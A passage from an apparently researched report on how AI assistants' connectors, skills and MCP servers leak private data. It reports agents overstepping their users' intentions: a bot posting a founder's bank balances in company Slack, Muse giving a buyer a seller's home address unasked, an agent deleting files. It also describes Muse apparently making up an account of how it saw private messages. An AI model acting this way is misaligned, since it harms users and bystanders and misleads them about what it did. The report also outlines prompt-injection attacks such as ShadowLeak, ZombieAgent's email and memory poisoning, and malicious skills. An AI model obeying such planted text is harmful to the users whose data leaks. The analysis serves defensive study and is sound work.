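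How much this route matters depends on how easily people might install a hostile connector. Zhao and colleagues call the assumption that a victim will do so "overly restrictive", since the victim must first trust an unverified server. Croce and South describe developers sharing servers through GitHub and community directories without security checks, and choosing them by function. Zhao and colleagues' view better fits a person who stays within an assistant's official directory, while Croce and South's better fits someone who adds servers found online, or skills from an open marketplace where malicious ones can appear.

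Some weaknesses of this kind exist on public servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of 414 MCP servers reachable over the internet in July 2026, lists 47 of them under "tool poisoning", a category it rates as critical. The term generally refers to instructions hidden in a tool's description. The count does not show whether the servers' developers were dishonest or how many people had connected an assistant to those servers.

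### Flaws in the code of honest tools

Harm can also begin with a programming mistake. Hou and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the scan of 15,452 servers described earlier. Their scanner finds the code that runs when an assistant calls a tool, then marks where outside data enters and where that data could do harm, such as in a command the server is about to run. It traces the data forwards from the first places and backwards from the second, and reports a possible flaw where the two traces meet.

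The scanner flagged 549 groups of possible flaws in 424 servers. The researchers rejected 216 at the first review, most often because the person making the request did not control where the data went. A stricter final review left 118 confirmed paths in 87 servers. The large drop is partly deliberate, because the scanner flags possible flaws broadly and the researchers wanted to report only what they could defend to a server's developer.

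These 118 paths are mostly flaws within individual servers, not leaks between connectors. In 111 of them, data could reach a point where the server would run it as code. Five involved database queries, and two could make the server contact an address it should not. The flaws come from developers' carelessness. Someone would still have to supply harmful input to exploit them, and the user would see an ordinary tool call.

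A tool's output can pass harmful content from an outside source to later operations. One confirmed server in the study looked up published security reports on an outside site and ran part of the site's reply as code. In eight of the 32 known cases used to test the study's scanner, a tool's output included outside content that later contributed to a harmful operation. A user or developer who assumes that output is safe because the tool itself is not malicious would miss this risk.

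### Assistants that pass on too much

Data can leak even when every tool works as designed. For example, a user might ask an assistant to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment from a transaction record. The file tool returns the whole record, including the card number and security code. If the assistant forwards all of it, the auditor also receives the card details.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure and define it as

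*D*_OE = (*D*_trans \ (*D*_nec ∪ *D*_int)) ∩ *D*_total.

Here *D*_total is everything the assistant retrieved from the source, and *D*_trans is the part it sent to a third party. *D*_int is what the user meant to send, and *D*_nec is anything else the task required. Transmitted data that belongs to neither *D*_int nor *D*_nec is over-exposed. In the example, this is the card number and security code. The definition excludes broad consent in terms of service, because a general clause about data use does not show what a person wanted to send on a particular occasion.

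The researchers then tested five agents, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on paths that led from a tool for reading private data to a tool for sending it to somebody else. The agents completed 2,337 of these tests at least once. In 759 of them, or 32 per cent, an agent sent too much data in at least one of up to five attempts. Agents sent too much in 26 per cent of all the attempts in which they completed the task. When an agent sent too much, about 80 per cent of the pieces of data it sent were surplus.

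The kind of task made a large difference to how often agents over-shared. They did so in 42 per cent of attempts with social and messaging tools, but in 5 per cent of attempts with data analysis tools. The software around the model also made a large difference. All five agents used the same model and tools, but the rate ranged from 12 per cent for Claude Code to 34 per cent for Codex.

These figures don't show how the products behave in normal use, because every agent ran on a DeepSeek model chosen for the test. The data was invented, and a program wrote requests designed to lead the agent down a particular path. Three language models voted on whether each piece of data was necessary. In a separate test on four purpose-built agents, human checkers agreed with 295 of 319 reported paths, which suggests that the method is fairly reliable. But for the five existing agents, the researchers inspected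 only representative cases.

The user sees a finished task. They would have to read the sent message to discover the extra data, and having to check defeats much of the purpose of delegating the job. They had allowed the assistant to read the record and to send an email, and assumed it would send only the part they had asked for, but neither permission included that limit.

An assistant can also reveal something that none of its tools returned. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a matching lunch. The contacts list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a question about whether a non-compete clause is valid. The assistant infers that the user may be looking for another job and mentions this in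 the report to the user's manager.

Qiao and colleagues constructed 1,000 cases in which no single tool result was enough to support a sensitive conclusion, but two or more together were. They gave these cases to six models, which on average completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent.

That high rate partly reflects the test's design. Every case contained data from which a sensitive conclusion could be drawn, and the researchers say the test does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. They also counted a leak whenever the conclusion appeared in the model's final answer. Such an answer may tell users little they did not already know about themselves, but it would clearly harm them if it went to a manager.

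The test shows a limit of approving connectors separately. Each essential tool result contained something the task required and one fragment of the sensitive conclusion. A user could not have prevented the inference by refusing one of those connectors without also stopping the task, and no approval screen for a single connector could have described that inference.

The company behind a connector may also keep the surplus data it receives. *ToolMinimize* (2026) considers operators whose tools work correctly but who store incoming data for profiling or resale, and others who link several calls from one session to build a picture of the user. The user cannot see the copying because it happens on the operator's computers.

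*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, lists leaks through combination and inference across a session among the least-studied risks.

### Flaws found in consumer assistants

Researchers have also shown leaks in products already in use. The security company Radware (2025) disclosed a flaw called ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, and ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) gives the date of the repair. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later flaw in ChatGPT's connectors. The security company LayerX found a third flaw, BioShocking, in browsers with built-in assistants. 文少 (2026) reported it in the Chinese trade press in *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险*.

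| Flaw | What the assistant could reach | What could leak | Reported to the makers | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Gmail, through ChatGPT Deep Research | Contents of the inbox | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | Services connected to ChatGPT, such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub | Mail, files, chat history and stored memories | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
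| BioShocking | The user's browser, through six products including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Claude's Chrome extension | Saved passwords, login cookies and private access tokens | October 2025 to January 2026 | Mixed: OpenAI repaired Atlas, but other products remained exposed at disclosure in June 2026 |

All three began with hostile text from an outsider. In the simplest form of ZombieAgent, an attacker emailed the victim, and data leaked when the victim later asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. Most of Radware's demonstrations used Gmail, but the company argued that any service ChatGPT could read might be both a way in and a source of data.

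In another demonstration, a file the user shared with ChatGPT added instructions to its memory, so later conversations leaked too. Disconnecting a mailbox would not by itself have removed those instructions. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which could lead ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

A victim would probably not have noticed the attack. According to a Radware press release (2026), the malicious activity took place on OpenAI's computers, so neither the user's device nor an employer's security software would have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw 81 days after the first report, in the same month that it moved connectors from a test version to general release, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Radware did not announce the flaw until January 2026, which kept the details from attackers while it was open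 but left users without warning.

Accounts differ on whether anyone used ZombieAgent to steal data. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, says that thefts "had already occurred". The entry contains a summary written by AI. Radware names no victim. The most likely source of the claim is a Radware executive's remark in the company's press release that attackers were "already exploiting" a blind spot in how companies oversee agents. The remark is about agents in general, and the release's legal notice lists it among the company's forward-looking statements.

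On this evidence, ZombieAgent worked in a demonstration against a real product, but no theft using it has been documented. No confirmed victim of ShadowLeak or BioShocking appears to be publicly known either. This is only mildly reassuring, because few victims would complain about an attack that left no trace on their side. OpenAI's records would be a better place to look for misuse of ChatGPT.

The fixes also had limits. Radware found ZombieAgent in the protections added after earlier attacks of the same type, so closing one outward channel had not removed the underlying weakness. In response to BioShocking, OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without changing anything, and Anthropic tried to fix the Claude extension, but LayerX found that the fix did not work. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within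 ten days that July. Claude's Chrome extension was again among the targets.

BioShocking did not depend on connectors at all, so a person who had carefully disconnected every outside service could still have been exposed.

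## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

Lin, Qiao and their colleagues found in laboratory tests that an assistant can disclose private data even when every tool is honest and nobody interferes. In autumn 2026, three people reported similar trouble with their real accounts. Two described overreach, where the assistant does something beyond what the user asked for. The third said an assistant had read messages without permission, but the assistant's maker disputes this.

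### Bank balances in a company channel

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, used Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In early October, a bot posted Mac's personal bank balances in his company's Slack under his name. Mac said the message went to the executives' channel. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified*, describes it as a "monthly financial audit". The post also listed card repayments and the costs of a home gym Mac was building in a barn.

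The leak required access to both Mac's finances and the company's Slack. Grok Bot had begun to offer personal finance and workplace features together. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot adds team workspaces, Plaid finance tools, and voice calls* (2026), an update announced that same week let bots search and manage a user's finances through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, and introduced bots that a whole team can share.

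SpaceXAI encourages people to run several bots at once. Its launch announcement, reproduced in *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), describes staff with a specialist bot for each area, such as expenses or the inbox, and another bot to manage them. Mac's agents shared one cloud computer, according to *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026), though someone who sets up a finance bot and a work bot might reasonably assume that each has only its own connections. Giving each bot its own job does not reduce the combined risk if they all have the same access.

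Mac had evidently expected his finances to stay private, since he asked the bot how it could get this wrong. It replied "That's on me" and offered to delete the post if it was still up, which would not help with colleagues who had already read it. A public explanation from SpaceXAI is hard to find, so the account rests mainly on Mac's posts and screenshots. The bot's apology is model-generated text, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong inside the system.

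Ancell's article includes the remark that Mac "should've read the fine print". He might have learned there that his agents shared a computer, but he could hardly have learned that one of them would send a personal report to his colleagues.

### A stranger at the door

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, tried Muse in late September as an experiment, letting it deal with buyers for a computer keyboard he had listed on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported for the Associated Press that Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer arrived late at night, and Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying he was there. Robb knew about none of this. The buyer had driven for half an hour and left angry and empty-handed, according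 to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*.

Meta first said it was investigating. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear at that stage whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Meta also contacted Robb to discuss what had happened. Robb later learned that the cause was an "always allow" setting he had accepted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. This setting is a standing permission, which stays in force without further approval. Robb had thought Muse would still check with him before it accepted an offer or shared his address.

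Muse therefore seems to have stayed within its formal permissions while doing something its user did not expect. With another item, it apparently failed to follow a clear instruction, suggesting that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press without further comment. The company's help pages warn that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions".

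Meta had tried to address this problem when designing Muse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Muse is supposed to ask before sensitive actions and proceed with lower-risk ones the user has already authorised. Meta's executives worried that people who have to approve every small step would start approving without thinking.

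The risk of an operation can depend on its content. A Marketplace message that answers a question about a keyboard's condition carries little risk, while one that includes the seller's home address carries much more. A standing permission to send messages covers both, unless the software also checks what each message contains.

Robb's case apparently involved only one connected service, because Marketplace both held the address and carried the messages. It is therefore weaker evidence than Mac's that joining separate services is dangerous, but it does show that abilities can combine badly within a single grant of access. Muse could read the profile, negotiate and write to strangers, and it needed all three abilities to bring a buyer to the house.

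### A dispute over private messages

Muse came to the Mac in September and can work with a user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Verge's account of Muse asking Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, about a conversation he was having in Apple's Messages app. Aten said he had never given Muse access to his messages. When he asked how it knew about the conversation, Muse replied that it had seen the notification previews and had not read his message history.

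Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the integration is "entirely opt-in" and that a user has to turn on both a Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, an Apple security setting that lets a program read protected files. Aten said he had turned on neither.

Some technical evidence supports Meta. Manton Reece, who develops the Mac app Micro.blog, added test code to the app that tried to read the Messages database on Reece's own computer. The operating system blocked the attempt because the app did not have Full Disk Access (Reece, 2026, *Muse privacy and trust*). Reece then tried to reach the database by controlling another program that had this access, and the system displayed a request for confirmation that Aten would have noticed.

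These tests make it unlikely that Muse read the message database without permission, but they do not cover notification previews, which Muse mentioned in its reply. Reece thinks Muse made up that explanation. If so, the reply is not evidence of how the text reached Muse, and Aten's report offers no other explanation. A record of Aten's Mac settings at the time could help settle the matter, but none appears to be public. Reece also thought it would be hard to reconstruct what had happened.

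If Aten is right, Muse obtained private text without the permission that was supposed to control access to it, but if Meta is right, a technology columnist had unknowingly turned on two separate settings. Soon after Aten's report, Apple announced new Mac controls on agents' access, without naming any company.

### Why a permitted transfer can still be wrong

Access permissions explain only part of what went wrong in these cases. Robb had allowed Muse to use Marketplace, and Mac's bots had access to both his bank data and Slack. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, offers a way to describe the rest. It holds that a transfer of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. A transfer can therefore violate privacy even if the sender obtained the information legitimately.

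The theory describes a transfer of information by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose a patient tells a doctor about an illness. The doctor may consult a specialist about the treatment, but telling the patient's employer would normally be wrong. Only the recipient and the purpose differ between the two cases.

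A connector's scope seldom specifies who may receive the data. A busy person can reasonably grant both "read transactions" and "post messages", but neither permission specifies whether the assistant may include transactions in messages.

| Case | Information | Original setting | Recipient | Usual expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac | Bank balances and spending | A customer's dealings with a bank | Colleagues | The customer decides who sees their finances |
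| Robb | Home address | A seller's Marketplace profile | A buyer | The seller has agreed to the sale and knows when the buyer is coming |
| Aten | A private conversation, or previews of it | Two people writing to each other | Muse | Only those two people read it, unless one of them shares it |

Mac's case is the clearest, since few people expect their private spending to appear in their employer's chat system. The same post could be acceptable elsewhere, such as in the Slack of a couple who run a business together and discuss their household finances there every week.

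In Robb's case, neither the information nor the recipient was unusual, because sellers often give buyers an address. But Muse broke the terms on which sellers normally do so, since Robb had not agreed to the sale and did not know that anyone was coming. Lin and colleagues' definition of data over-exposure would probably miss this, because it excludes anything the task required, and a home pickup requires an address. Contextual integrity accounts for the harm better because it also considers those terms.

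Aten's case is harder to judge, even apart from the disagreement over the facts. Most people accept that spam filters and backup services process their private messages. But an assistant that asks about a conversation may seem more like a third person reading along. If Aten did opt in, the norm changes for him, but the person writing to him may still have expected an ordinary private exchange.

The example points to a limit of the theory, which works best where people share settled expectations. Personal assistants are too new to have many. Nissenbaum also accepts that an unfamiliar transfer can be justified if it serves people and the purposes of the setting better than the old practice. An assistant that uses a flight confirmation to move a dinner reservation breaks an old separation between services, but most travellers would welcome this. The theory identifies transfers that need a justification,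 but people can still disagree about whether the justification is good enough. Programmers would also struggle to turn these expectations into rules, because people rarely write them down.

### People who never agreed

Connecting a mailbox also exposes the people who wrote to it. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent reading a user's inbox or texts is also reading what friends and family sent, even if they never explicitly agreed. These senders see no approval screen, usually have no setting to change, and may not know that the assistant exists.

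Some Meta employees have found this uncomfortable. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, recounts a report that Muse reminded one of them, on her personal phone, to answer a message her sister had sent on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Encryption protects a message on its way between phones, but the recipient's phone has to display it as readable text. The sender has no control over which software the recipient allows to read it.

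Companies usually treat the user's permission as sufficient. Meta says Muse learns about users and the people they interact with from public information and from what the user has "chosen to share". The user makes that choice, even though some of the information is about someone else. Meta also trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. If a user discusses a friend's message with Muse, the message could therefore become training material without the friend having any say.

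The number of people affected is hard to estimate. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that 3.9 billion Meta users could contribute to Muse's memory of friends, family and contacts. That figure is the size of Meta's audience, so it is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate. Walsh (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, claims that Muse builds detailed profiles of relationships, including those with people who never installed it, and updates them hourly. The essay is a polemic, and calling Muse a surveillance network goes well beyond anything Meta has acknowledged. But Meta's statement confirms the narrower point that Muse learns about people other than its user.

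Even if few people connect their email to an assistant, most people's emails could still reach one through somebody they write to. Suppose 5 per cent of people have connected their email, and someone who hasn't regularly writes to 50 others. If each of the 50 independently has a 5 per cent chance of using an assistant this way, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. For someone with 20 correspondents, it is 64 per cent. Friends and colleagues tend to adopt new products together, so the real chance would be higher in some circles and lower in others. The calculation also ignores how many correspondents have assistants, though ten assistants would hold far more of the person's emails than one.

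An assistant can also harm third parties. Robb's buyer lost an evening because of a message that appeared to come from Robb. The buyer had not chosen to deal with an AI agent and had no obvious way to tell that one had written the message.

### Data that remains after access ends

Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. That limited what Muse could do next, but the buyer still had his address. The assistant can also keep its own copies of data from an app after the app is disconnected.

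Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, gives the example of an agent that gains access to a credit card. The agent can also see the card's past transactions, and Bagheri says it will take them in within seconds. His description fits a connector that copies records in advance better than one that fetches them on demand. Users can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

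As a result, withdrawing access doesn't fully undo granting it. Someone might connect a bank account for an afternoon to prepare a tax return and give the assistant several years of transactions. Disconnecting the account that evening keeps out only future transactions, which may be a small part of the total. Months later, an assistant that kept the old balances in its memory could include them in a report, and by then the figures might be wrong as well as private.

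In terms of contextual integrity, the purpose for which the user shared the records has ended. Keeping them may still be useful, for example to answer a question about last year's return, but it needs a separate justification.

Both large makers offer ways to remove data. Muse's users can delete their message history and some other information. OpenAI lets people ask to see, correct or delete their personal information, although their rights vary by country. Users can also stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this does not automatically delete what a dot has already received. In each case, users have to know that they need to do more than disconnect. The friends whose messages the assistant read are in a worse position, since deleting a message from their own account may not remove a copy or summary from someone else's assistant.

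### How often does this happen?

A few press reports can show that a failure is possible in a real product, with real data and no attacker, but not how common it is. No systematic count of errors by personal assistants appears to exist, and incident monitors such as the OECD's rely largely on press coverage.

The same number of press reports could result from very different rates of failure. Suppose a million people use an assistant for a month. If one in 1,000 has a serious incident, there are 1,000 incidents, and if the press reports one in 500 of them, the public hears of two. If only one in 100,000 has a serious incident, there are ten, and if the press reports one in five, the public still hears of two, even though the rate of failure is a hundred times lower.

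The people in these reports are also unusual. Mac invests in technology, Robb reviews it and Aten writes about it. The reminder about the Signal message went to a Meta employee. Axios mentions an earlier case in which an OpenClaw agent deleted files from the computer of Summer Yue, who also works at Meta. People like these may connect more services than most and test them harder, and so run into more errors. They also have an audience when something goes wrong. An ordinary user with the same problem might complain to a friend or to customer support, and no journalist would hear of it.

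Visible harm is also more likely to be reported. Robb found out because a stranger came to his house. If Muse had sent a buyer private information and the buyer had ignored it, Robb might never have known.

The reports can't be used to rank products either. Both Muse cases came within weeks of its launch, when the software was new and journalists were watching closely. Dots don't appear in the main cases, but they were even newer than Muse, so their absence is little evidence that they are safe.

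Laboratory studies such as that of Lin and colleagues have a known number of attempts but don't involve realistic use. The assistants' makers are better placed to produce a useful figure. Meta, for instance, could in principle count how many of Muse's proposed actions Sentinel allows, blocks or refers to the user. Meta would still need to check with users afterwards, because the count would probably include the message with Robb's address as an authorised action.

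## Who checks the connectors, and who answers for the combination?

Most connectors and skills reach users through a directory where developers list their work. The directory's owner can examine each item before anyone installs it, but cannot see which other items a particular user already has.

### What the directories check

OpenAI opened its ChatGPT directory to outside developers in December 2025. Under its rules at that time, it reviewed each app before listing it, and developers had to resubmit a listed app to change its tools or their descriptions. Anthropic also reviewed connectors for Claude's directory. Its policy in the same period required accurate descriptions, required labels that distinguished read-only tools from tools that change or delete things, and barred connectors that move money.

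These reviews check what a connector offers more reliably than what it does later. Many listed connectors run on their developers' own servers, so a developer can change how a connector handles requests without changing the description that was reviewed.

A listing in the official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, shows who published a server but not whether the server is safe. Publishers have to prove that they control the account or web domain in the server's name. The registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to other directories that reuse its entries.

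ChatGPT and Claude also let users add custom connectors from outside their directories by entering an MCP server's web address. These connectors bypass the directory review, and OpenAI and Anthropic both warn users that they have not verified these connectors. An employer can restrict custom connectors on work accounts, but people with private accounts decide for themselves whether to add them.

ClawHub, the directory for OpenClaw's skills and plugins, is open to any publisher and relies mainly on automated checks. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, two outside scanners, SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, examine each skill, and ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, weighs their findings together with the skill's instructions, files and declared permissions. Another version of the same policy adds VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service.

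The audit mainly checks whether a release's name, description, requested access and contents match what a user would reasonably expect. Each release gets a status, such as "Pass", "Review" or "Malicious", and a separate risk level for how much power it has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts might get "Review" and medium risk even if nothing is wrong with it. OpenClaw hides low-confidence findings from the public page and warns that a pass is no guarantee.

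According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can also report malicious or misleading items after they are listed on ClawHub, which can hide a listing or ban its publisher. ClawHub does not maintain or patch other people's code, so it sends reports of ordinary security flaws to the skill's developer. If the developer has lost interest in the skill, the flaw may go unfixed.

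### How many malicious skills did ClawHub hold?

Published counts differ widely, mostly because ClawHub grew so fast. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions 335 malicious skills and a directory of more than 5,700, but gives no date for either number. Together, the two numbers suggest that about 6 per cent of skills were malicious.

The figure of 335 almost certainly comes from *ClawHavoc* (2026), in which the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. About 12 per cent of the skills were therefore malicious at that time, twice the share that the mismatched figures imply. ClawHub would have passed 5,700 skills between this audit and Koi's update of 16 February.

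Three later studies add data on ClawHub. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the directory's contents in March, June and July. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched an April copy for malicious skills. This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who conducted the MCP census. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) collected the directory's scan results at the end of May.

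| Date in 2026 | Skills listed | Malicious skills found | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-February | 2,857 | 341 (12%) | Koi |
| 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) | Koi |
| 20 March | 33,399 | Not counted | Xiong and Zhang |
| 20 April | 66,157 | 627 (0.9%) | Zhao and colleagues |
| 31 May | 67,478 | Not published | *ClawHub Security Signals* |
| 22 June | 65,175 | Not counted | Xiong and Zhang |
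| 14 July | 68,096 | Not counted | Xiong and Zhang |

The drop between May and June may reflect removals, different ways of counting, or both. Xiong and Zhang's own two crawls, six months into the boom, suggest that growth had slowed sharply. March and April accounted for 63 per cent of the listings visible in June. Of these, 26,229 dated from March, nearly 850 a day, which is far more than a small team could read.

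The fall from 12 per cent to below one does not mean ClawHub became twelve times safer. Koi used different detection methods from Zhao and colleagues, and the April count excludes anything ClawHub had already removed. The large number of new listings would also have lowered the percentage even if no malicious skills had been removed.

Other figures describe samples. Unit 42, a security research team, cites an early finding by Bitdefender that about 17 per cent of the OpenClaw skills it analysed were malicious. The company Snyk confirmed that 76 of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second directory, or 2 per cent, were malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) also gives the figure of 76 and explains that it is a minimum, because the researchers had no time to check every flagged skill by hand. They also counted copies of the same skill separately.

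The number of malicious listings depends heavily on how many copies a few publishers upload. In the April data, two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627 malicious skills, and a third publisher for another 20. If the first two had each uploaded one skill, the total would have been 77. A user's risk depends more on how often people install the listings, and Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of skills had 47 per cent of downloads. None of these studies appears to report how many people installed a malicious skill.

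### What the scanning caught

OpenClaw responded to the early findings by adding VirusTotal scans, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* reported in February 2026. ClawHub packages each new skill and checks whether VirusTotal already has a verdict on it. If not, ClawHub uploads the package, and a language model examines the instructions and code. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, adds warnings to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a clean skill becomes malicious.

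OpenClaw said from the start that this was "not a silver bullet". Virus scanners look for harmful code, but a skill can also do harm through plain-language instructions to the assistant. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a skill for editing presentations. Its instructions call for a backup after editing, and its script sends a file to an outside server. Backups are routine and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to read the instructions and the script together to see that the user's presentation leaves the computer.

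Results after February were mixed. The 552 skills from the two main publishers were still in the April copy, about two months after the scanning began. By 15 July, all 552 were gone, and only 23 of the 627 malicious skills could still be identified, each labelled "malicious" or "suspicious". *MalSkills* (March 2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three directories, including ClawHub, that already had security checks.

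People also need to check the results of researchers' own scanners. In a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, 80 per cent of the skills that Zhao and colleagues' scanner flagged were malicious. Across all of ClawHub, it flagged 2,473 skills, of which the researchers confirmed 627, or 25 per cent, as malicious. Malicious skills are rare in a real directory, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than genuine finds. Blocking every skill the scanner flagged would have removed about three doubtful or harmless skills for each confirmed malicious one.

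Xiong and Zhang examined how well ClawHub's scanners agreed in June. Three scanners (a language model, a program that analyses code without running it, and VirusTotal) had each given a verdict on 61,990 skills. At least one flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on 23,702, or 38 per cent of the total. Most of these flags meant "suspicious". The language model called 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

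To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers experienced in software security judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language model had caught 61 per cent of the skills the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25 per cent and the code analyser 22 per cent. The reviewers would also have flagged about a quarter of the skills no scanner had flagged.

Xiong and Zhang could check only the 276 skills whose June version exactly matched their archive from March, and they weighted the results to that group, so these rates apply only to it. "Needed attention" covered ordinary privacy or financial concerns as well as malice. The audit therefore shows that a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence of safety, but not that a quarter of unflagged skills are dangerous.

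Other users provide little extra scrutiny. In June, 78 per cent of listings had neither a star nor a comment. About 85 per cent of the readable skills contained text suggesting at least one sensitive ability, most often running commands or using the network. That figure comes from matching words and patterns, so some skills may only mention an ability they never use.

Checking ClawHub from outside also became harder during the study. The public archive of skill files went offline, and the site stopped showing the text of comments.

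### Weak code and exploitable code

A well-meaning developer can still write a connector that an attacker can misuse. Two surveys of MCP servers seem to conflict on how common this is, with headline figures of 86 per cent and 4 per cent.

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned 222 servers written in Python, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub. It looked for patterns that match entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It found at least one match in 191 servers (86 per cent) and 15,962 matches in all, an average of about 84 per affected server.

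The second survey, *Hunt Them All* by Oliveira and Fiser, comes from the security company Trend Micro. They had an AI agent search more than 19,000 code repositories for vulnerabilities, and it reported 17,558. A second pass left just over 15,000, from which they drew a random sample of 2,287. Another agent kept 438 of the sample, and the researchers checked those by hand. They judged 93 exploitable, which is 21 per cent of the cases they checked and 4 per cent of the sample.

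The 86 per cent is the share of servers with at least one suspicious pattern, while the 4 per cent is the share of suspected flaws that a person thinks an attacker could really use. Both can be true because most servers can have a suspected flaw even if attackers could use few of those flaws.

The surveys also define a flaw differently. More than half of Kumar and colleagues' findings are missing or faulty checks on who is making a request and what that person may do. Oliveira and Fiser told their agent to ignore servers without such checks, because most MCP servers lack them. Ignoring such a server is reasonable if only its owner's computer can reach it, but would be a serious omission if it is open to the internet, so neither rule suits every server.

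Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 600 to 1,650 of the 19,000 repositories are exploitable, with a central figure of about 770. They get 770 by applying the 4 per cent rate to the number of repositories, but that rate is per suspected flaw. Applying it to the 15,000 suspected flaws gives about 610 exploitable flaws. Some repositories probably contain several, so the number of exploitable repositories could be lower still. It could also be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 sampled cases that the last agent discarded, and some of those may be real. They allow for this in their upper figure of 1,650.

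The 4 per cent figure describes the reliability of an AI scanner's warnings, not the chance that a particular connector is unsafe, so it should reassure someone choosing a connector less than it does. Neither survey covers what happens when the assistant uses a server together with other connectors.

### Why approving each item does not approve the set

A mail connector that reads mail, a web connector that fetches pages and a chat connector that posts messages all deserve to pass ClawHub's test of coherence. Even a stricter reviewer would not object to any of them individually, yet together they complete the lethal trifecta.

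A skill is even harder to judge alone, because it often has no access of its own. Xiong and Zhang note that the same skill text can have different powers on different computers, depending on the assistant's tools. Instructions for preparing a weekly summary pose little risk when the assistant is connected only to a calendar. If it is connected to a bank account, a mailbox and a company chat, the same text could lead to something like the audit that Shane Mac's colleagues read. ClawHub therefore has to assume some typical setup when it gives a skill a risk level.

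There are too many combinations to test them all in advance. A catalogue of 4,000 apps contains almost 8 million pairs and more than 10 billion groups of three. ClawHub's 68,096 skills form about 2.3 billion pairs.

A directory could instead label each connector by what it can do, and the assistant could compare the labels when a user adds a new one. The check would then cover the combination that the user has installed. But the labels would have to stay accurate as connectors change. If a user has 30 connectors and each changes once every three months, one of them changes about every three days on average.

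Most scanners do not look for combinations even within a single server. Zha and colleagues, who searched 10,121 servers for chains of tools, also ran four other scanners on their sample of 100 servers. Of the 19 chains they had confirmed, a language model that simply read the code found six. Three established scanners, including a version of the A.I.G scanner that ClawHub uses, found none, because the researchers ran them in modes that examine each tool separately. A.I.G did find 70 genuine flaws in single tools.

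Their scanner still misses several kinds of chain:

- chains that run from one server to another
- chains of more than four tools
- chains through any of the 9,654 tools, about 11 per cent of the total, whose code it could not locate
- chains that depend on an outside service whose code is not public.

It also assumes that the server's developer is honest, and its collection ends in July 2025. It filters out doubtful cases to reduce false alarms, but this also removes some real ones. With the filters off, the researchers confirmed 27 chains instead of 19, but they had to check 96 reports instead of 20.

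The first gap matters most for personal assistants, because a user's mail, calendar, bank and shop usually sit on separate servers. Zha and colleagues left chains across servers for future work because data can pass between them in so many ways. Their total is therefore a very poor guide to how many dangerous combinations an ordinary user has.

### When no single connector is at fault

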